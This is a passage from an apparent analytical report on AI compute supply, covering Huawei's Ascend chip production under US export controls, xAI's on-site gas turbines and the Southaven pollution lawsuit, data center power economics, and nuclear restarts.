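Very little of the early output would help to train frontier AI models. Musk's AI business is building a training cluster with 440,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs and aims to have 13 gigawatts of compute by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. Even on Musk's schedule, Terafab will not have made chips in volume by then. Tesla's AI5 chip performs roughly as well as an Nvidia H100, and Tesla has cut the chip's planned memory from 144 gigabytes to 96, which suits a car better than a training cluster.

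Terafab could also help other AI developers by moving Tesla's orders out of crowded factories. Tesla's AI5 chip may miss volume production in 2027 partly because the company's design partner gave its limited TSMC capacity to more profitable work for Microsoft and Google. But the 1,600 wafers a month that Tesla's cars would need equal only about 1% of TSMC's 3-nanometer shipments in late 2025, and Tesla has placed some of its orders with Samsung under a $16.5 billion contract. Terafab would add much more to the supply for frontier AI if SpaceX used it to make data center chips for its own models or for the customers who rent its compute. Until Terafab could also make memory, those chips would still need HBM from the same three suppliers that everyone else uses.

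## Huawei's chip manufacturing under export controls

Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, also designs Ascend, China's leading line of AI accelerators. US export controls deny it access to the best chip factories, chipmaking machines and memory. Huawei cannot buy ASML's EUV machines at all, while Terafab may have to wait years for them.

China has plenty of electricity, however. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that the country generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030. OpenAI has warned Washington that this "electron gap" threatens the American lead in AI. Two-thirds of the new capacity should be renewable, so it will produce less energy than the same capacity in gas or nuclear plants. But at the power use that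 Epoch AI estimates for one of Huawei's largest data centers, all the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 would draw about 1.8 gigawatts, which is less than the capacity China plans to add every three days.

### What the controls cover

The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and began restricting the whole Chinese chip industry in October 2022. The Netherlands and Japan have also imposed restrictions. The controls cover high-performance AI chips, advanced chip design software and essential manufacturing equipment, including extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, according to ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026). In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

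Huawei got around some of these rules. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. The Decoder reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made at TSMC. Chinese companies also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the months before the memory controls took effect. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei's output up to 2025 is therefore poor evidence of what China can make alone. Epoch AI expects the stockpiles to run out in 2026.

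### Printing fine patterns without EUV

Huawei's main manufacturer is now SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC prints its finest patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at a wavelength of 193 nanometers, and the best DUV machines have a numerical aperture of 1.35. The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure is roughly proportional to wavelength divided by aperture. That ratio is 143 nanometers for the best DUV machines and 41 for a standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, so the finest features from a single DUV exposure are about three and a half times as coarse.

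SMIC makes finer features by exposing the same layer repeatedly, a technique called multipatterning. Engineers split a dense pattern into two or more sparse ones, each with its own mask. The fab prints and etches one set of lines, coats the wafer again, and prints another set in the gaps. It can also deposit a thin film on both sides of each line and then remove the line, leaving two narrow walls in its place.

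Every extra round of patterning takes machine time and adds a risk that dirt or misalignment will ruin a chip. If each round spoiled just 1% of the chips, 30 extra rounds would spoil about a quarter of them. TrendForce (2025) cited a Taiwanese newspaper's view that multipatterning probably lowers the yield and efficiency of N+3, SMIC's most advanced process. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. This slows learning because engineers who change a manufacturing step in January may not see the finished chips until September.

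N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the version of TSMC's N3 that Nvidia uses for Rubin. *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026) reported that some wires in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip, made on N+3, are closer together than those in Intel's Panther Lake. But *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) found that the chip is still much less power-efficient than foreign rivals.

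Low yields have changed Huawei's designs. Epoch AI calculates that at a defect rate where 70% of small phone chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work. The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. At the same defect rate, about 18% of the 910C's dies and 35% of the 950's would work. Huawei also sells imperfect chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes many versions of the Ascend 950, in which Huawei pairs its weaker processors with its weaker memory.

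### Factories, tools and memory

The Chinese state is paying for part of the effort. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. That money is spread across many companies and several years, while TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026 alone.

Huawei has set up a chip tool company, SiCarrier, and is expanding its own factories. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* cites a Financial Times report of three such factories, and Tom's Hardware reports that the new ones could eventually make more than SMIC's comparable lines do now. In July 2026, DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* noted reports that a Chinese-made DUV machine had entered mass production. That would make China less dependent on ASML for this older type of machine, but Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce more advanced ones until after 2030.

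Analysts disagree about whether SMIC or memory limits Huawei more. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's limited capacity is the immediate problem. In 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck, with capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Its baseline for Ascend chips uses at most 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of the Ascend 950's size. If 35% of the dies work, 20,000 wafers a month would supply about 6 million two-die chips a year, four times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Even if the yield is half that, memory is the tighter limit for Huawei. SMIC could still be the main obstacle for smaller designers that get the capacity Huawei leaves.

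Huawei announced its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. It developed the memory with CXMT, China's largest memory maker. The Ascend 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of the older 910C, while the 950DT has 4 terabytes per second. Epoch AI suspects that the 950PR's memory is closer to the kind used in phones, partly because an apparent photograph shows it too far from the processor to be HBM.

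The 950PR and 950DT suit different stages of answering a user. A model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), which takes a lot of calculation for each byte it moves. It then writes the answer piece by piece (decode), which requires reading its weights from memory repeatedly. Huawei aims the 950PR at prefill, so it can save scarce HBM for the 950DT. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase the capacity it uses for HBM from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

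### Many weak chips in one system

Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell GPUs. Each Ascend chip is about a third as fast as a Blackwell GPU by SemiAnalysis's estimate, so Huawei's system is about 1.8 times as fast as Nvidia's. It uses about four times as much power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and therefore more than twice as much electricity per calculation.

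In China that is a reasonable trade. The system draws roughly half a megawatt. At $56 per megawatt-hour, the price Tom's Hardware gives for some Chinese regions, a year's electricity costs about $250,000, which is little compared with the likely price of 384 accelerators.

Larger systems are harder to use well. Huawei planned to ship one with 8,192 chips in late 2026 and one with 15,488 a year later. In CloudMatrix, every chip can send data at full speed at the same time. The 8,192-chip system is divided into eight pods of 16 racks, with 64 chips per rack, and data traveling between pods passes through shared links that can become congested. Performance therefore depends on software that keeps most traffic within each pod. Epoch AI points out that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well this works.

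In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack one layer of logic on top of another, which would fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. Export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding the layers. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and produce little heat, and doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Stacking is difficult because both layers have to work. At Epoch AI's assumed defect rate, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1% of two-layer chips the size of the largest AI dies would.

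### How many Ascend chips Huawei makes

Some estimates of Huawei's output are in dies and others are in chips. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned as many as 1.6 million dies for 2026, including inventory, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, so the plan would yield at most 800,000 of those chips. Epoch AI estimated how many chips each source of memory could support, and its total of 1.5 million for 2026 matches what Huawei itself expected, as reported by the Wall Street Journal.

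| Estimate | Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 805,000 chips | Shipments, many with stockpiled TSMC dies |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 chips | Production |
| Bloomberg | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million dies | Huawei's plan, including inventory |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips | Production with memory from all sources |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 240,000 chips | Only chips with Chinese-made HBM |

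Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million chips would need about 3 million dies, nearly twice Bloomberg's figure. The Ascend 950's smaller dies probably explain part of the difference, since SMIC can get more of them from each wafer. The total consists of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs without HBM, 430,000 Ascend 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 320,000 Ascend 950DTs, a quarter of them with smuggled HBM. The smuggling estimate is the weakest part, because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls it highly speculative.

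The 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the equivalent of 23 million H100s that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. The Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the four-year-old H100. The CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, also estimates about 4% for 2026 and expects Huawei's share to fall to 2% in 2027.

Huawei itself acknowledges a shortage. It has brought its next chip forward to early 2027, but *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes the company's "candid admission that supply cannot keep up." In September, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

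### The Horinger data center

Huawei's data center campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China, offers a partial check on these figures. Cottier and Bye studied the campus for Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026.

The researchers started with the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a building indicate how much power its servers can draw. They left out one zone whose buildings had too few cooling towers for AI servers. The four remaining finished buildings had cooling for 286 megawatts of servers.

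Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also looked for signs of operation in satellite images. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the tower fans had colored ghost images, which appear when blades are turning because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments. Three buildings seemed to be running. Only about 76% of the server racks in the surrounding district are reportedly in use, so Epoch AI estimates the power of the servers in those three buildings at 170 megawatts.

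Satellite images can't show which chips are inside a building, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each one held the Ascend models Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together equal about 81,000 H100s, or roughly 7% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2.

The 90% confidence interval for Horinger's compute is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. The 7% figure assumes Colossus 2 has about 1.16 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's other figure for Colossus 2, 1,475,000, would lower Horinger's share to 5.5%. Horinger has far less compute than Colossus 2 under all of these estimates.

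Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly two and a half times as much as Colossus 2, which fits the general picture of ample power and weak chips. Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion. That figure is less informative about Huawei because it probably reflects a standard assumption: it works out to $38 million per megawatt, the same as Amazon's New Carlisle site. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger today, though China's total compute could be spread over many smaller sites.

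### DeepSeek's use of Ascend chips

The best public evidence that Ascend chips do useful work comes from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer. On December 1, 2026, it released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek said the system already handles a large volume of user traffic.

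凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives the company's figures for the Ascend 950DT. With prompts averaging 98,440 tokens (pieces of text), half of all answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens a second. That is fast, but the system had already stored its work on an average of 97.2% of each prompt, so the chips had only about 2,800 new tokens to process. The figures show that Ascend chips can serve a popular model well, but not how many chips it takes or how Nvidia's would compare.

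The record on training is weaker. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. More recently, the food delivery company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible.

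Huawei's software is also improving. Epoch AI considers it years behind Nvidia's, while Shan and Patel, who tested an Ascend 950PR, call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. DeepSeek can't buy enough Nvidia chips, so it has a strong reason to fix Huawei's software.

### Do the controls slow China or help it?

Critics argue that the export controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. In August, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported that SMIC was using 93.7% of its capacity and raising prices. Its profit more than doubled in the third quarter, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). Ma, writing in a Chinese state newspaper, cites industry observers who consider the shift to domestic chips irreversible whatever the US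 government does. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also links the controls to faster Chinese chip production and more efficient AI models.

The export controls probably sped up the growth of China's chip industry. Without them, DeepSeek would have had little reason to spend its engineers' time on Huawei's Ascend chips. But China had strong reasons to build its own chips once the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, so some of this growth would have happened anyway, and looser controls now might not slow it much.

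*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the controls are really about AI and should be judged by how much compute China gets. By that test they are working, though with leaks. The CFR calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. That is plausible, since an H200 does at least as much arithmetic as an H100 and Huawei's output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The largest leak may be the legal rental of foreign cloud computing, which already exceeds Huawei's output for the year. According to ServerNews, Chinese companies are renting the equivalent of about 1 million H100s this year and could rent 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

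The case that the controls will backfire depends mostly on what happens after 2030. Epoch AI expects China's memory shortage to ease by 2028, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Epoch AI calculates that even if China's HBM capacity grew eighteenfold by the end of 2030, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

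## Colossus and on-site gas power

American AI developers can buy far better chips than Huawei, but they have more trouble powering them. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI got around this problem by running its first Colossus data center, in Memphis, on rented gas generators. Other developers have since done the same. The generators for a second Memphis data center have led to litigation in federal court.

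### Why a grid connection takes years

Before a large data center or power plant connects to the grid, the grid operator simulates how the project would change power flows at peak demand. If a line or transformer would overload, the utility has to design, price and build an upgrade. Operators handle requests mostly in order of arrival, and the waiting list is called the interconnection queue. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Data centers wait in a separate but similar queue, so these figures are only a rough guide to their delays.

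Joining the queue is cheap, so developers often request connections for one project in several places. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. A withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of later projects, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. In October 2025, data centers totaling 143.5 gigawatts were waiting to connect in Texas, where demand on the main grid had never exceeded 85.9 gigawatts. Operators now ask for larger deposits and study projects in groups, but the backlog has kept growing.

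Even after approval, projects have to wait for equipment. *US Grid Constraints*, a June 2026 SemiAnalysis report by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, puts the wait for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid at three to four years, up from about 18 months. It describes utilities that promise a data center 500 megawatts in 2027 and later push the date to 2029 because transformers or high-voltage breakers are late, often without paying a penalty.

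These delays can occur even when there is plenty of energy. Utilities build the grid for a few hours of very high demand, and 42% of generating capacity in Texas sat idle for half of 2024. Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers and lacks only connections. That is fair for most hours of the year, but the country is also running short of capacity at peak demand. PJM, the largest US grid, has secured a 14.4% reserve for 2027–28, about 6.5 gigawatts short of its 20% target. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect spare capacity across the country to run out by 2027. A generator at the data center helps with both this shortage and the connection delays, while a new power line can't fix the shortage.

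### The first Colossus

xAI installed 100,000 GPUs in Memphis in about four months, or 122 days by its own count. It used an empty factory, so it didn't have to put up a new building. When the data center opened, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 megawatts. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so that would have run around 6,000 GPUs. xAI made up the difference with on-site gas turbines, which eventually totaled 422 megawatts.

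xAI avoided the wait for new turbines by renting them. In Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, the main machines are 16-megawatt turbines from a rental company, Solaris Energy Infrastructure. Each is small enough for ordinary trucks to carry and can be running within weeks. Another supplier, VoltaGrid, provided 34 truck-mounted gas engines.

The site also needed batteries. During training, thousands of GPUs calculate at once and then pause to exchange results, so their power use can jump or drop by megawatts in less than a second. A generator can't adjust its fuel that quickly. If the mismatch between supply and demand pushes the frequency too far from the normal 60 cycles a second, breakers trip and the servers lose power. xAI installed Tesla Megapack batteries, which absorb power when demand drops and release it when demand jumps.

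xAI meant the generators to be a bridge. Once the utility had upgraded the connection, the data center would move to grid power and keep the turbines as backup, which saved the cost of separate diesel generators. Training suited this plan because a run can restart from a saved copy after an outage. The site, most of which Anthropic now rents, could take on work that needs steadier power after the grid connection arrived.

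### A power plant across the state line

Colossus 2 is in Memphis, just north of the Mississippi border, but its main power plant is in Southaven, Mississippi. Pandey and colleagues say xAI chose a border site to improve its chances of getting a permit quickly. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it needed no air permit for turbines that stayed on trailers and left within 12 months.

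xAI started with 18 turbines that August and kept adding more, without telling the state beforehand. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, reported in July 2026 on regulators' emails that revealed the larger fleet. By the middle of that month there were 69. The regulator had told reporters in May that xAI didn't have to notify it of additions, according to Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*.

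On July 30 the state and the company agreed on dates to shut down all 69 machines. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* lists each one, and the listed figures add up to 1,776 megawatts.

| Temporary turbines | Pollution control | Rated capacity | Latest shutdown date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Water | 290 MW | August 2026 |
| 2 | Water | 55 MW | December 17, 2026 |
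| 14 | Catalysts | 231 MW | December 31, 2026 |
| 42 | Water | 1,200 MW | March to July 2027 |

The water cools the flame, so less nitrogen oxide forms. Catalysts clean the exhaust much more thoroughly, but only 13% of the plant's capacity had them. The state let 13 of the 14 turbines with catalysts stay past their 12-month limit because supply problems had delayed the permanent plant. Even so, all 14 have to stop before most of the dirtier machines do. The company shut off the first 11 turbines by the end of August, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026).

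Neighbors object to the noise and the pollution. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, compares the noise to a plane that takes off and never leaves, and reports that a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle it. Children in one nearby family say it keeps them awake. Residents filed a proposed class action in June, and Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that they say the noise has also lowered their home values.

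The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over the pollution in April. Earthjustice, whose lawyers are on the case, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. It estimates that the 27 turbines named in the suit could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. Nitrogen oxides form smog and can cause breathing problems, and formaldehyde causes cancer. By November, the alleged potential emissions of nitrogen oxides had passed 5,000 tons, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. That increase is roughly in line with the plant's growth. These figures are for potential emissions, so the actual amounts may be lower.

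The company says it cares about being a good neighbor and is removing the mobile turbines as permanent power comes online. It has also promised silencers, more sound walls and better emission controls. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, report that the company is trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to settle noise complaints and partly to house construction workers.

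The lawsuit depends on whether a turbine on a trailer is a "mobile source" that needs no permit. The NAACP's lawyers argue that the exemption is for much smaller engines and that a turbine can legally count as stationary even when mounted on a vehicle. xAI replied that it had relied on the state's decision. According to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, it also argued that states are mainly responsible for enforcing air standards and that the law allowing private groups to sue polluters is unconstitutional.

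The federal government took xAI's side in June. The Justice Department told the court that the NAACP "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" because the turbines power AI that the military uses (quoted in *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit*, Mississippi Free Press). On October 19, the court refused to let the department end the case. That month, the department also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it had the power to end the suit (Moltzen (2026), *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

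On October 30 Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that she found the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules Mississippi has adopted, and that the state's view doesn't bind the court. She also rejected the constitutional argument. The ruling doesn't shut the turbines down, but it weakens xAI's claim to the exemption it relied on for the whole temporary plant.

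The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year for a single continuing violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the total would be about $1.2 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic pays SpaceX in rent each month. An order to stop the turbines would therefore hurt the company much more than a fine.

In March 2026, the state issued a permit for the permanent plant, covering 41 turbines totaling 1.2 gigawatts. The NAACP (2026) objected that the state had held the hearing on Election Day, nearly three hours from the people affected. The plant may be too small. Epoch AI estimates that the servers at Colossus 2 can already draw 1.246 gigawatts before cooling, and *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reported another expansion in November. The company will need grid power or more generators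 to replace the temporary fleet and keep growing.

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Small gas turbines are either aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted to drive a generator, or industrial turbines, which are designed for use on the ground. Reciprocating engines work like car engines but can be over 14 meters long. Large combined-cycle plants use a gas turbine's hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. Most figures below come from Pandey and colleagues and date from late 2025.

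| Generator | Cost per kilowatt | Delivery and installation | Share of fuel energy turned into electricity | Start from cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines | $1,500–2,000 | 12–36 months for delivery, then often a few weeks | About 33–40% | 5–20 minutes |
| Reciprocating engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months in all; large ones can take 10 months to install | Higher than small turbines at partial load | About 10 minutes |
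| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install | 49–57% | Not published |
| Combined-cycle plant | From about $1,500 | 4–6 years from planning to operation | Over 60% | 30 minutes or more |

In practice, delivery dates matter more than efficiency. Pandey and colleagues find that the supplier with an available order slot tends to win the deal. One of Meta's gas plants in Ohio combines three turbine models with multiple engines, which will complicate maintenance but probably got the plant running sooner.

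Engines handle heat and dust better than turbines, and losing one small engine matters less than losing one turbine. But a 2-gigawatt plant might need 500 engines. If each engine needs a minor service every 2,000 hours, the staff would do about 40 services a week.

Fuel cells make electricity without a flame. Oxygen ions pass through a ceramic layer and combine with hydrogen from natural gas, releasing electricity, water and carbon dioxide. The cells emit hardly any smog-forming pollution, which makes permits easier to get. But they are expensive to buy, and their cell stacks need replacing every five or six years.

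SpaceX seems to think the price is worth paying. It has applied for an air permit for 4 gigawatts of Bloom Energy fuel cells at a planned $24 billion data center in Texas (Walton, 2026, *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells*). Bloom had said it could be making 2 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026, so this site could take two years of output at that rate.

### How much backup an isolated site needs

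The US grid delivers power about 99.93% of the time, or all but roughly six hours a year. A data center with no grid connection has to buy spare generators to come close to that reliability. Pandey and colleagues analyze a site that needs 200 megawatts, including cooling, and uses 30-megawatt turbines.

Seven turbines running at 95% of full load supply the 200 megawatts. An eighth is a backup in case one fails, and a ninth allows for maintenance, bringing the site's total capacity to 270 megawatts. If a turbine fails, the other six can produce 180 megawatts at full load. Batteries would have to supply the missing 20 megawatts until the eighth turbine starts. If that took 10 minutes, they would need to deliver only 3.3 megawatt-hours.

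The value of the spares is easy to calculate if we assume, purely for illustration, that each turbine is ready 95% of the time and that the turbines fail independently.

| Turbines bought | Time with at least seven ready | Hours a year below full power |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 69.8% | About 2,640 |
| 8 | 94.3% | About 500 |
| 9 | 99.2% | About 73 |
| 10 | 99.9% | About 9 |

The same site could use 26 engines of 11 megawatts each, or 286 megawatts in all. It needs only 19 at full load, and on the same assumptions at least 19 would be ready 99.997% of the time. Many small machines therefore provide much more reliability for only slightly more capacity. With one very large turbine, the site might need a second power plant as backup. But a broken gas pipeline would stop all the engines at once, so spare engines alone cannot guarantee 99.997% availability.

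Turbines produce less power in thin, warm air, so the number the site needs might rise to 10 or 11 in a hot climate. Even in mild conditions, Mississippi's order puts the expected output of each of Southaven's 16.5-megawatt turbines at only 13 megawatts.

Nine turbines, including spares, would cost $460 million to $540 million at $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt. If each megawatt earns $10 million to $12 million a year, opening a 200-megawatt site six months early brings in $1 billion to $1.2 billion. That is about twice the cost of the power plant, though part of the revenue has to pay for chips and fuel.

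Some developers are also buying less backup. Meta aims for only 99% uptime at many of its own AI data centers, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. That allows about 88 hours of outages a year, so the nine-turbine plant would probably be reliable enough.

### Turbine orders and the forecast for 2028

By June 2026 the wait for a gas turbine had grown to three or four years, about twice the historical norm. At the end of 2025 the three big makers (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi) were taking orders for 2028 and 2029 and selling nonrefundable reservations for later years.

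Turbine makers are expanding cautiously because earlier booms were followed by slumps. GE shipped more than 60 gigawatts of turbines in 2001, but its annual output later fell below 10. It now plans to reach 24 gigawatts a year without enlarging its factories. The hardest parts to make are the blades, which have to survive extreme heat. Four Western companies make most of them and also supply aircraft engines.

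Despite this backlog, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast more than 40 gigawatts of US data centers on on-site power by 2028. They expect data center construction to rise from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 gigawatts in 2030. The grid adds only about 15 gigawatts a year of capacity that operators can count on at peak demand, and homes and factories need some of it. Ontiveros and colleagues conclude that on-site power will supply well over half of new data centers from 2028. They expect the market for the equipment to pass 50 gigawatts a year in 2029.

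That is about as much as GE Vernova and Siemens together plan to make for the whole world around then, and utilities want turbines too. The forecast therefore depends on engines, fuel cells and new manufacturers. This has some support, as twelve suppliers had each won more than 400 megawatts of US data center orders by the end of 2025, and more turbines were appearing on the resale market by June.

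I would expect the forecast to be too high rather than too low.

It measures the gap between the power developers want and what the grid can supply, and assumes that developers will fill nearly all of that gap and get enough chips for the new buildings. Air permits can take a year or more even in Texas, and the Southaven ruling makes it riskier to start with unpermitted turbines on trailers. Local opposition is growing too. Harress reports that voters in several parts of the country rejected data center projects in November.

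### Flexible demand, and solar with batteries

A data center could also get more from the existing grid by drawing less power from it when demand peaks. It can postpone some of its computing, run its backup generators or use batteries. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think this could free tens of gigawatts, but they doubt it will spread quickly, given the commercial and regulatory obstacles.

Cutting power use occasionally looks much cheaper than waiting for a grid connection. A 1-gigawatt data center that earns $10 million to $12 million per megawatt each year would lose about $60 million by halving its power use for 100 hours a year, but $10 billion or more by waiting a year to connect. Batteries could reduce the smaller loss. Colossus 2 is installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of them, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, which could replace half a gigawatt of grid power for almost 12 hours.

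Texas adopted rules for such arrangements in 2026. Under one, a data center that normally uses 150 megawatts might have to drop to 100 when power lines are overloaded. Under another, a 1,000-megawatt site could run at full size on the existing power lines if it never took more than 100 megawatts from the grid and generated the rest itself. The site wouldn't be connected any faster, but it could use more of its capacity sooner. Even with flexible demand, a data center still needs transformers and lines for its normal use, and those can take years to arrive.

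Solar panels with batteries avoid both the turbine backlog and the air permit. US developers are adding more than 20 gigawatts of each a year. On the grid, however, each new solar farm adds less to reliability than the last because solar farms all produce power during about the same hours. Four-hour batteries help only with shortages that last up to about four hours.

A site running on solar alone would need about 4 gigawatts of panels to supply a steady gigawatt, if panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average. At six acres a megawatt, those panels would cover nearly 40 square miles. Getting through a 15-hour night would take 15 gigawatt-hours of batteries, about two and a half times what Colossus 2 is installing, and several cloudy days would take far more. A developer could use gas generators for the cloudy days instead. They would burn less fuel and pollute less than at a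 site running entirely on gas, but the developer would still have to buy nearly as many of them.

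## Restarted nuclear plants and new fission reactors

Nuclear plants run day and night without the batteries that solar power needs, and because they burn no gas, they avoid the air permits that delay gas turbines. But new plants are slow to build. The last two large reactors completed in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened about seven years late. Technology companies have therefore signed contracts for existing reactors, including some that had closed, and for new designs from companies that have never run a commercial plant.

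The best-known contract is for Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania. Its owner, Constellation, closed it in 2019 because it was losing money. (The 1979 accident happened in Unit 2, a separate reactor next door.) Constellation (2024) announced that Microsoft would buy the plant's power for 20 years and that it planned to reopen the plant in 2028 as the Crane Clean Energy Center. The company now expects to restart the reactor in the second half of 2027, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026).

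Crane will send its 835 megawatts to the grid rather than directly to data centers, and Microsoft will count the output against the electricity its data centers use in Pennsylvania, Chicago, Virginia and Ohio, as Data Center Dynamics' *Three Mile Island nuclear power plant to return* explains. If the plant runs as well as it did in its last year of operation, it will produce about 7,000 gigawatt-hours a year, roughly what a data center with one gigawatt of servers uses. Microsoft's data centers still need their own grid connections, which the contract won't speed up.

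### Bringing a closed reactor back

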